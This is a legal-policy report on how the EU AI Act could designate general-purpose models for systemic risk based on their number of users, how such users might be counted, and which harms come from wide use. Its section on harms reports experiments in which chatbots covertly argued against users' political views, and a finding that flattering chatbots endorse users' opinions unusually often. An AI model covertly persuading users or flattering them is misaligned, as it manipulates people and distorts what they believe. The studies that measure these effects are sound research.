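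Which models the definition covers also changes over time. When better models appear, a former frontier model can lose its classification even though its risks and uses have not changed, which Hacker and colleagues call the "moving target problem". They also point out that if progress stalled and many models performed about equally well, it would be unclear which were the "most advanced".

### How reach could tip the balance

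Under the intermediate answer, a systemic risk must be significantly greater at the frontier, but the designated model need not be at the frontier itself. A somewhat weaker model may pose less of the same risk per user but have so many more users that the total risk is just as large.

Suppose that businesses let models work unsupervised in their computer systems, and give the most advanced model the most access because it can do the most. Suppose also that each year this model causes a serious failure at one in 10,000 of its business users, while a slightly weaker model causes equally severe failures at one in 30,000. The risk per user is three times as high for the most advanced model, so on the level-of-risk reading the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. But if the most advanced model has 5,000 business users and the weaker one has 60,000, the expected number of serious failures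 is 0.5 a year for the most advanced model and 2 a year for the weaker one. In that sense the weaker model has at least an equivalent impact.

The same calculation does not work for every model or every risk. A much weaker model that cannot work unsupervised would cause almost no failures of this kind, so additional users would make little difference. The risk per user from stereotypes in stories may be no higher at the frontier, in which case the definition excludes it however many users the model has. Reach also matters little for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to build a weapon will look for the most helpful model available. A million more office workers using a weaker model to write emails would hardly raise that risk. Reach therefore matters most where harm arises from ordinary use but still depends on fairly advanced capabilities.

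A strict objection to this view is that if a model below the frontier can cause the failures, that part of the risk exists without high-impact capabilities and so is not specific to them. Only the additional risk at the frontier would count. The best reply is that Article 51(1)(b) requires only equivalence. If it required capabilities identical to those of the most advanced models, it would be redundant, since point (a) would already cover any model that qualified. The provision therefore has a purpose only if the Commission may accept some shortfall in capability, and Annex XIII allows it to consider reach when deciding how much.

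The intermediate answer also suits a case that is likely to arise. A company trains a frontier model, and over the next two years thousands of business products incorporate it while competitors release better models. The company then persuades the Commission that the model no longer has high-impact capabilities. Under the narrow answer, the model must lose its systemic-risk classification, whatever its users depend on it for. Under the intermediate answer, the Commission could designate it if it still presented advanced risks and its reach made up for the gap in capability.

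The case for designation is weaker for the hypothetical model from the beginning of this report, which has 50,000 business users and was trained with 10^24 operations. Its low training compute does not prove that it is weak, because compute is only a rough measure of capability. But if it is clearly less capable than the best models, and its main dangers are errors and biases that all language models share, its number of users is not enough to justify designation.

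### The Commission's interpretation

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission emphasizes capability. Paragraph 5 describes systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models" and able to have a significant impact on the Union market, but does not mention reach. This description is narrower than the one in Article 3(65), which links the risk to capabilities but does not expressly require the model to be among the most advanced.

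Paragraph 34 is harder to reconcile with designation for reach. It lets a provider show that its model presents no systemic risk by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. Under paragraph 35, the provider should send actual or forecast benchmark results, and preferably other information about capability, such as the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. The listed evidence does not include the number of users. If the reasoning in paragraph 34 also applies to designation, a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present a systemic risk, however many people use it.

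But the Commission leaves more room for designation based on reach in section 2.3.4, which covers designation. It says it may designate a model with capabilities "or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities", based on the criteria in Annex XIII. It does not explain how an impact can be equivalent to a capability, and it does not discuss reach. In paragraph 42 it adds that it can still designate a model after accepting the provider's arguments against classification. If it had accepted that the model lacked high-impact capabilities, and the model had not improved since, a later designation would need another basis.

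The Commission's public questions and answers give more weight to impact. The December 2024 version listed the number of users first among its examples of designation criteria, but the later version put evaluations of the model's capabilities ahead of it. The later version still describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and cites Article 3(65). Those words aren't in that article. They come from the designation test in Article 51(1)(b), which the Commission seems to have read into the definition of systemic risk. If a court did the same, most of the conflict between the two provisions would disappear.

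The two FAQs that the Commission published after the guidelines are less clear about reach. In the FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission explains that designation accounts for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. This does not settle whether reach is enough, because a model trained efficiently with less compute can have frontier capabilities. In the Service Desk FAQ, the European Commission writes that "some powerful AI models that are widely used" could pose systemic risks, which combines capability with reach. Its shorter descriptions of models with systemic risk also vary. An answer about enforcement refers to "the most advanced models" (European Commission), while the factpage *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* uses "most advanced/impactful" (European Commission).

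Of these documents, the guidelines matter most, because the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. They do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, but they partly constrain the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court held that an institution that publishes such rules for itself limits its discretion and may not depart from them without reasons compatible with principles such as equal treatment. A provider facing designation for its model's reach would therefore quote paragraphs 5 and 34, and the Commission would have to explain why section 2.3.4 allows a different approach.

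Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category without resolving the uncertainty about general-purpose models. The Commission's varying descriptions support this view. They leave the Commission free to designate a popular model below the frontier, but they also give the model's provider good arguments for a legal challenge.

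### How the Court of Justice could decide

Since *Merck* (1983), the Court of Justice has routinely considered a provision's wording, its context and the objectives of the rules to which it belongs. The Court's case law on recitals, legislative history and translations limits how far each side could rely on the AI Act's inconsistencies.

Recital 111 is the best support for the broad answer, but it cannot override Article 3(65). In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that an act's preamble is not legally binding and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot support an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of those provisions. The Commission therefore could not rely on the recital's "or" to disregard Article 3(65)'s requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

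The recital could still help explain Article 51(1)(b). In *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989), the Court accepted that a recital may help interpret a rule, although it cannot itself be one. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact", and reading "an impact" as market impact due to reach would not contradict the article. However, the recital does not fully support this reading, because its sentence on reach also attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

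The Act's purpose does not decide the matter either, because the legislators wanted to promote innovation and the uptake of AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Protection is a reason to cover popular models that could do widespread harm, but innovation is a reason to spare smaller providers duties designed for frontier models. The principle in *Saarland* (1988) is more useful. When only one of several possible interpretations keeps a provision effective, the Court prefers that one. This counts against both the narrow answer, which leaves the words "or an impact" with almost no effect, and the broad answer, which leaves the word "specific" with almost no effect whenever the Commission designates a model.

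The Court accepted in *Wightman* (2018) that the origins of a provision can be relevant to its interpretation. But in *Antonissen* (1991) it refused to use a declaration in the Council's minutes that had no basis in the wording of the law. The drafts of the AI Act could help show that "an impact" once referred to reach, but they could not establish an intention that the legislators never expressed in the adopted text.

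All language versions of the AI Act are equally authentic under *CILFIT* (1982), and under *Bouchereau* (1977) the Court resolves differences between versions by looking at the purpose and general scheme of the rules. The German, French and Spanish versions of Article 3(65) use *spezifisch*, *spécifique* and *específico*, and all three connect the word with the high-impact capabilities. They also keep the "or" between reach and negative effects. The link to high-impact capabilities is therefore not a slip in the English text, but the translations do not show whether "specific" refers to a category of risk, a level of risk or a shared capability.

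The intermediate answer is the strongest because it gives some effect to every provision. Reach can influence a designation, as Annex XIII requires, and "an impact" can make up for a moderate shortfall in capability. The Commission must still identify a risk that grows significantly with advanced capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires. This answer depends on a generous reading of "specific", in which a model can present a risk specific to high-impact capabilities without having those capabilities itself.

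A court that found this reading too generous could adopt the narrow answer and annul the designation. It could rely on the Commission's statement in paragraph 34 that systemic risks are specific to high-impact capabilities, and accept that the reference to an equivalent impact is largely a leftover from an earlier draft. A court could instead treat Article 51(1)(b) as a special rule that determines by itself which models belong to the class. It would then use Recital 111 to interpret "an impact", and a model far below the frontier could qualify through its reach. But the court would have to explain which systemic risks the provider must assess under Article 55 if none of the model's risks fit the definition of systemic risk.

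## How would business users and end-users be counted?

If reach can decide whether a model somewhat below the frontier is designated, the Commission needs to know how many users the model has. Points (f) and (g) of Annex XIII refer to registered business users and registered end-users but give no method for counting either. Depending on the method, the same model can have a few thousand users or several million.

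### What the Act leaves undefined

Article 3 of the EU AI Act has 70 definitions, and none of them covers a business user, an end-user, registration or reach.

"Business user" could mean only a company that builds on the model, as the Presidency explained it in October 2023, or any firm whose staff use a chatbot. The Act defines a term for each, but Annex XIII uses neither. A "downstream provider" integrates a model into an AI system, and a "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A translation agency whose twenty employees draft letters with a chatbot is a deployer but not a downstream provider, and such firms surely far outnumber those that build AI products.

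It is also unclear whether to count companies, accounts or people. A bank may buy one account for 5,000 employees, or each of its departments may open its own.

Registration is no simpler, because people open accounts with services, which may belong to a company other than the model's provider. Röttger and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, mention Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which businesses can use Anthropic's model Claude. Those businesses have their accounts with Amazon. If only accounts with the model's own provider count, a provider could sell mainly through resellers and stay below 10,000. If accounts with resellers count too, the provider may not know its own number.

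The words "made available to" suggest access rather than use. Article 3(10) defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and does not require the customer to do anything with it. Point (f) refers to users rather than the market, but it is most naturally read in a similar way, so that a business counts once it has an account through which it could use the model. The contrast with the Digital Markets Act supports this reading, because that law counts "active" business users, not "registered" ones.

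Under this reading, a provider that releases a new model to its 12,000 existing business accounts has made it available to 12,000 registered business users on the first day, before anyone has sent it a request. The count then reflects the size of the provider's customer base more than the model's use. The same is true of an old model that the provider still offers but hardly anyone chooses.

Point (f) does not specify a period either. "Has been made available" could include firms that closed their accounts years ago, or it could cover only those with an account on the day the Commission decides.

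The largest uncertainty is whether to count those who use a model through another company's product. If a software firm builds an invoicing program on a model and sells it to 11,000 businesses, those businesses have received an AI system, which the Act distinguishes from a model. On a strict reading, the software firm is therefore the model's only business user in the chain. But the third draft of the Code of Practice, as Röttger and colleagues quote it, listed the number of a model's end-users among the factors that may create systemic risk, and included in that number those who use a system containing the model. A draft code cannot settle what the annex means, but it gives the wider count some support.

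### Counting under the two platform laws

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) shows how much detail a workable count needs. It defines a business user as a person or company that uses a platform service commercially or professionally to provide goods or services to end-users, or while providing them. All other users of the service are end-users. An annex explains whom to count for each of ten kinds of service.

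Each user counts once per period, a month for end-users and a year for business users, however often they use the service. The monthly figure is an average over most of the financial year, so the platform can leave out an anomalous month, but not a peak that recurs every year. Business users are counted by account, so a firm with three accounts counts three times. If a service has no business accounts, each firm counts once. For end-users, the platform must report how many signed in and, if people can also use the service without signing in, a further figure that includes them, based for instance on IP addresses or cookies. The platform may approximate these figures, but it must explain its method and the risk of over- or undercounting. The annex does not give it a legal basis for tracking users.

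The definition of an active business user varies greatly between services. For a search engine, it covers every business whose website is in the index, even if the business has never dealt with the search company. For an operating system, it covers developers who published, updated or offered software for it during the year. For a virtual assistant, it covers developers who offered an application or function that works through the assistant. Ten thousand is therefore a tiny number for a general search engine, but it could be a demanding one for an assistant. The AI Act's negotiators adopted the number without any of these rules. The rules for operating systems and assistants are the closest analogies for a model that other companies build on, and under either, a firm that only uses a chatbot internally would not count.

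The Digital Services Act uses a single measure, average monthly active recipients over the past six months. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), sellers and advertisers count alongside consumers. A person counts on a platform by seeing content, even without an account, and on a search engine by submitting a query and seeing results. Companies should, where possible, avoid counting someone twice for using two devices or web addresses, and may leave out bots if they can identify them. They may not profile or track people to make the count more accurate. In *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA*, ten Thije and van Hoboken trace difficulties with this measure to the fact that an active recipient need not be a registered user.

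| | AI Act, Annex XIII | Digital Markets Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the count | Model | Service | Service |
| Business users | Registered; 10,000 for the presumption | Active; 10,000 | Part of the total |
| End-users | Registered; no threshold | Active; 45 million | Part of the total; 45 million overall |
| Period | None | A year for business users, a month for end-users | A month, averaged over six |
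| People without an account | Outside the wording | Included | Included |

The first row describes the main obstacle to borrowing either method. A chatbot that offers four models is one service, so its total number of users does not measure how many people used each model.

### A method for counting a model's users

Röttger and colleagues designed their method for models. They define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, meaning that they give it an input and it responds. Typing a prompt, uploading a document for analysis and calling the model from a program all count. Reading an article written by a model, having a model filter one's email and receiving an automated decision do not. They exclude this indirect exposure because including it would count almost every internet user as reached by every major model.

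That is a sensible practical limit, but it leaves out some of the people a model affects most. If an insurer's staff use a model to assess claims, the count includes the staff but not the claimants. The study is more inclusive on third-party products than a strict reading of the annex, because it defines a model's reach as the combined reach of all the AI systems that give people access to it.

The paper then proposes metrics that companies can easily calculate and limit to the Union. For a chatbot or another user interface, the proposed metric is the number of registered users who send more than *N* requests to a specific model within a time *T*. For people without an account, it is the number of IP addresses that send more than *N* requests, which is less accurate because one person may use several addresses or hide their location with a virtual private network. For an API, it is the number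 of customers who make more than *N* requests to the model within *T*. The paper recommends this over counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's programs, because one customer can create many keys and use each of them with several models. It also rejects counting requests, because one customer can make many.

They suggest a month for *T*. They leave *N* open, but want it to be higher than 1, so that a single trial does not count, and low enough to include casual users.

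The study rules out measures from public sources, such as downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, search volume and news coverage. These indicate that a model is popular, but not how many people in the Union used it last month or whether the number has fallen since. Some do not work for closed models, and some are easy to manipulate. The study also rejects surveys, because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which model answers them, let alone which version. The Commission would also need large, representative samples, perhaps every month, which would be expensive.

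Only companies that offer models can therefore supply the numbers, and the proposal depends on their reports. It would work as follows:

1. Each company counts everyone who made more than *N* requests in the month to any general-purpose model it offers. If the total is below a reporting threshold, it has nothing to report. The authors expect this threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of companies to report.
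2. Each company above the threshold reports three monthly figures for each model: registered users of its interfaces, IP addresses of unregistered users, and API customers.
3. The enforcement authority adds up the figures for each model across all companies.
4. It compares the monthly total with a trigger threshold, probably in the millions. Above that level, the model's reach becomes a relevant factor in assessing its systemic risk.

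The third step corrects a weakness in the API figure. One API customer may run an app with a million users whom the company selling API access cannot see. The company that runs the app has to report those users itself.

Both thresholds are provisional, because nobody knows how many companies offer models or how many people each company serves. The proposal predicts that a few companies will serve most users and many small ones will serve the rest. Companies would start reporting several months before the thresholds were fixed, and the reporting threshold could then be set to capture, for example, 90% of use or the 100 largest companies. A company that crossed it would keep reporting until it could show that it no longer met the threshold.

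The proposal fits point (g) of Annex XIII, which concerns end-users, better than point (f). It does not count business users separately, so it cannot show whether a model has the 10,000 needed for the presumption in point (f). The legislators set no threshold for end-users, and a total in the millions could give the Commission a rough sense of how many a model has, although it would include people who never registered.

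### The same model under each method

Suppose a provider offers a model through an API and through its own chatbot. It has 12,000 registered business accounts in the Union, all for the API. Only 7,000 of them used the model in the past year, and the same 7,000 used it last month. The chatbot has 2 million registered users, and people without an account used it from another 300,000 IP addresses. Another company has built an app on the model, and the app has 4 million users. For simplicity, assume that all these users are in the Union, that the chatbot and app users were all active last month, and that every active user made more than *N* requests.

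| Method | Count | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XIII, point (f), by registration | 12,000 business accounts | 10,000 | Presumption applies |
| Annex XIII, point (f), by activity | 7,000 business accounts | 10,000 | Presumption does not apply |
| Annex XIII, point (g), provider's own chatbot | 2,000,000 registered end-users | None | One criterion among seven |
| Digital Markets Act method, for the provider's service | At most 7,000 business users and about 2.3 million end-users | 10,000 and 45 million | Below both |
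| Digital Services Act method, for the chatbot | About 2.3 million recipients | 45 million | Below |
| Röttger and colleagues | 6,307,000 users | Probably millions | Depends on the threshold |

The rows for the two platform laws only show how those laws count users, since neither law regulates models as such. The last figure is the sum of 2,000,000 registered chatbot users, 300,000 IP addresses, 4,000,000 app users and 7,000 active API customers.

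The company behind the app has one of the 12,000 business accounts, so it counts as one business user under point (f), but it adds 4,000,001 to the total in the last row. If it switched to a competitor's model, that total would fall to 2,306,999, while the number of registered accounts would fall by at most one. On the literal reading of point (f), a successor to the model would have 12,000 business users on the day of its release, although its monthly total would start from zero.

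### Double counting and versions

Röttger and colleagues describe three ways their method counts users twice, though they expect the overall effect to be negligible. Someone may use the same model through two companies, or through one company's chatbot and its API. The method also counts an API customer that runs an app in addition to the app's users.

They are clearly right about the API customers, who make up only 7,000 of the 6,307,000 users in the example. Overlap between services could matter more. If all 2 million registered chatbot users also use the app, the model has at most about 4.3 million users, which would put it below a trigger threshold of 5 million. But the two companies could measure this overlap only by comparing their users' identities, which would be hard to justify when even the platform laws do not allow companies to track people for a more accurate count. Counting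 IP addresses adds errors in both directions, because one person may use several and a whole office may share one.

The method could also undercount users by splitting them between versions. The study gives gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a dated version of an OpenAI model, as an example of what the authority would have to count. If a provider releases a new version every few months and many customers keep the old ones, several million people may be using nearly identical models, none of which reaches the threshold. Adding the versions together would require a rule on when a modified model becomes a new one, which a separate study in the same collection covers.

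### Who would have to report

Röttger and colleagues use "provider" to mean whoever makes a model available for people to use, and they note that the Act defines the word differently. Replicate, which offers access to Meta's Llama models through an API, is a provider in their sense, as is a firm that runs a model on its own network for its staff. Under the Act, the provider of Llama is Meta. Many of the hundreds of companies that Röttger and colleagues expect to report would therefore not be providers of the models in question under the Act, so its duties on model providers would not apply to them.

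The paper leaves open whether the Act permits a reporting duty of this kind. The most obvious basis is Article 91. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request information from providers of general-purpose AI models to assess their compliance, and each request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline. The article's third paragraph, which appears on RGPD's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* page, also lets the Commission request information from a provider if the scientific panel needs it for its tasks and makes a substantiated request.

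These powers suit a one-time request to a developer for its number of business accounts. Even then, the compliance ground is weak for a model below the compute threshold, because its provider has no duty that depends on the number of users. A request through the panel would avoid that problem. But neither power seems to support monthly reports from hundreds of companies, least of all from those that only host or use someone else's model.

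The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the AI Office a further power that could help with part of the count. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it can demand information for that purpose. It might learn how many users the provider's own chatbot has. It may use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those presumably include designating a model. The power would not normally cover the third-party app, so the count would still lack 4 million of the 6.3 million users in the example.

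The Commission can specify the criteria by delegated act, so it could define a business user, choose whether to count registered or active accounts, and set the counting period. A general duty to report every month goes well beyond specifying a criterion and would probably need a new law.

### Open-weight and on-device models

All of these methods depend on a company that can see who is using the model. Open-weight models may have no such company, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters the developer publishes and run the model without contacting the developer again.

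A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can count its users' requests. Röttger and colleagues would include both public services and private ones, such as a company's internal chatbot. They exclude individuals who run a model only for themselves, because making these people report would be impractical. They also expect too few such users to affect a total in the millions.

This assumption is reasonable for enthusiasts with powerful computers, but much less safe for people whose phones and laptops come with small models installed. If such a model runs entirely on the device, no server receives the request, yet one manufacturer could supply it to millions of people. The study does not make clear whether these people would count as private users or as users of the manufacturer's interface. If they count, the manufacturer would have to collect usage data from the devices, which it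 may have promised not to do.

Point (f) works even less well for open-weight models. A developer that lets anyone download its model without an account has made it available to every business in the Union, but has no registered business users. The presumption would never apply, however many businesses relied on the model, unless accounts with the download site or hosting companies counted. Download counts are no substitute, because one company may download a model once for thousands of employees, while another company's software downloads the same file every day.

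The Digital Markets Act suggests a partial solution for on-device models. Under the Act, an operating system's end-users are the people with a device on which the system was activated, updated or used at least once in the month. A manufacturer could count end-users of an installed model the same way, without seeing anyone's requests. The count would include people who had the model but never used it, which is close to what "made available" means in point (f). No similar method exists for a business that runs downloaded weights on its own servers without reporting it.

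### Whether 10,000 is a low bar

The published figures show how many users the most popular AI service has in the Union, but not how many of them are businesses. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly active recipients of ChatGPT search in the Union for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold in the Digital Services Act. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the Commission had already designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August, making it the first AI chatbot in that category.

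This figure covers one feature of a service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that an earlier count of 159.1 million included only some of ChatGPT's users in the Union, because the chatbot does not search the web for every answer. OpenAI also does not break the figure down by model. The figure is therefore too low for the service as a whole and may be far too high for any single model the service uses. OpenAI warns against using the average for anything other than compliance with the Digital Services Act.

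The same page gives no number of business customers, and the law does not require one, because it counts businesses and consumers together. The Digital Markets Act does require companies to count business users separately, but they report the number to the Commission, and only if they meet all of that law's thresholds. Röttger and colleagues found very little public information on how many people use each model, and even less that was specific to the Union.

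Even so, the threshold of 10,000 in point (f) is almost certainly low for a leading service. It equals one business user for every 18,560 recipients of ChatGPT search. If one recipient in a thousand had a registered business account, there would be about 185,600 such accounts, more than 18 times the threshold.

Whether a smaller provider reaches 10,000 business users depends on how they are counted. If every registered account counts, including free and dormant ones, a company that lets businesses sign up online could pass 10,000 without much effect on the market. If only companies that offered a product built on the model during the year count, as with virtual assistants under the Digital Markets Act, perhaps only the most popular models would reach 10,000. That Act also requires 45 million end-users, about seven times the total for the invented model. Since the wording of point (f) favours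 counting registrations, the presumption is probably easy to meet, and meeting it is weak evidence of how much businesses in the Union depend on the model.

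## What harms come from wide use rather than advanced capability?

A model's number of users matters for systemic risk only if wide use can itself cause harm. Röttger and colleagues explain that chat assistants influence what information people see and how they see it, which may gradually change what each user knows and believes. When millions of people use the same model, these small changes may add up to a change in society.

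The argument covers only risks that a model presents when many people use it and would not present otherwise. It leaves out the effects of AI as a whole, such as lost jobs, and the dangers of using a model in a critical setting such as a hospital. Röttger and colleagues think most of the remaining risks come from bias, by which they mean a model's tendency to select information or frame a discussion in a particular way. They give four examples:

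- Political bias. A model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it may win over some of its users.
- Sociodemographic bias. A model that repeats gender or racial stereotypes could reinforce prejudice, even outside areas such as hiring and lending that other parts of the Act regulate.
- Cultural bias. A model that favours American norms could make societies more alike, and could serve less-represented groups worse.
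- Misinformation. A model that gives misleading answers about climate change may leave some users with false beliefs.

These harms differ from the risks people associate with frontier models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and there is no consensus on how likely or severe those risks are. Röttger and colleagues do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe its harms are "almost certainly materialising right now", because the models involved already have so many users. The harms of reach come from ordinary use, whereas frontier risks come mainly from deliberate misuse, so the two take different methods to find and reduce.

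Röttger and colleagues cite no experiments to support this account. The account assumes that a biased model changes its users' minds, that a model need not be among the best to do so, and that the changes last or accumulate. Researchers have since tested each assumption, at least for political opinions.

### Persuasion by larger and smaller models

Most experiments on chatbots and political opinion instruct the model to persuade people. They therefore measure how much a model could shift opinions if its provider wanted it to, which is more than an accidental bias would shift them.

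*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after a conversation with one of 19 models, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to an earlier part of the study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

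Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training compute added only about 1.6 points. Two same-size versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage in which a developer adjusts how a model behaves. Greater persuasiveness also tended to come with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 version to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

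The most relevant result for models below the frontier concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta trained with about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the threshold in the compute presumption. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9. That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much compute to train.

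*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with written messages that supports the same conclusion. In it, 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on a policy, most of them after reading a short text by a researcher or one of 24 models. A text from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the best models of the time. Larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did perfectly.

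Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) give capability more weight in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, they tested how persuasive seven models were on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, a conversation with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, because a similar study of an older model had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

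However, the experiments did not separate capability from post-training. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although Chen and colleagues cite its strong result on a difficult test of expert knowledge. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is better evidence because it gave some models of different sizes the same post-training. It found that larger models were more persuasive, but that post-training can have a larger effect than size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between a small model and the frontier may have widened since.

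A model's persuasive effect in a single conversation therefore depends partly on its capability. The total number of people it persuades also depends on how many people use it and whether they have conversations with it that could persuade them.

### A biased chatbot in everyday use

A few experiments come closer to what Röttger and colleagues have in mind. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises one by Fisher and colleagues, in which models with a partisan bias moved users' policy opinions and budget choices toward that bias, even when it conflicted with the users' own party. Merely recognising the bias did little to protect users.

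An explicit warning seems to work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 participants in which a chatbot argued against misconceptions. A strong warning that the chatbot favoured the opposing party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and a milder warning by 23%. A biased model's popularity may therefore slightly limit its persuasiveness, since journalists and researchers are more likely to expose bias in a widely used model.

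The closest test is a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). First, 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version that argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

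Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). One open conversation moved them about ten times as much, by 0.36. If participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden version brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. The third of users expected to give the chatbot the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third expected to give it the fewest had 0.78, but the chatbot moved both groups' opinions about equally. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect grew. This is evidence against the idea that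 a model's influence on each user builds up gradually, at least over two months.

A side experiment supports the threat model more strongly. Before the main trial, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media positively to some and gave others a balanced view. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. This resembles the example of a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks. A bias probably matters most on subjects that users raise themselves.

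Politics is a small part of what Americans discuss with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of one week of these conversations in September 2026, in which about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues and about 0.51% concerned elections or voting.

In a test separate from the main trial, a single conversation with either of the models behind the chatbot moved opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation, so the small effect in the main trial was not due to weak models. The total effect of a bias therefore depends mostly on reach, and more on the number of relevant conversations than on the number of users.

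The biases of real models may also point in different directions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that the same model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. It also cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do. A model that agrees with everyone could strengthen opinions on both sides without changing the average, so measuring average opinion would not reveal any resulting harm to public debate.

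### Errors in answers about the news

Factual errors are easier to observe than changes of opinion. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit led by the European Broadcasting Union (an alliance of public broadcasters) and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions, based on what audiences search for, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

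These results reflect more than the models' capability. Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, but it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, not counting those in quotations, at about 14% compared with 20% for ChatGPT. Most of its problems were missing or incorrect sources, which may have more to do with how Google built the product than with the model. The auditors also chose the free default versions, which may not use a company's best model, because most people probably use them.

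Newer, more capable models generally make fewer errors. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the first and second rounds. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 hallucinated (produced false information) at a rate of 40% and GPT-4 at a rate of 29%. Wider use exposes more people to a model's errors, so a popular model well below the frontier would combine a high error rate with a large number of people affected.

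The audit did not compare the assistants with the sources people would otherwise use. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test that did, run by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The testers put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The chatbots mostly corrected the false claims and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore see less of this kind of misinformation.

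Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is more positive about browsers that summarise the news, as its title indicates. The evidence shows that errors are common, but not that wide use of chatbots leaves people worse informed than they would otherwise be.

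### A small effect on 10 million people

The field experiment allows a rough estimate of what a small effect on each user would mean at scale. If hidden persuasion changes the vote of 1 user in 100, then among 10 million users it changes

10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 votes.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. For 10 million users, the effect could be anywhere from 160,000 votes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one. The true effect is probably above zero, because the more detailed opinion scale showed a small but statistically significant effect.

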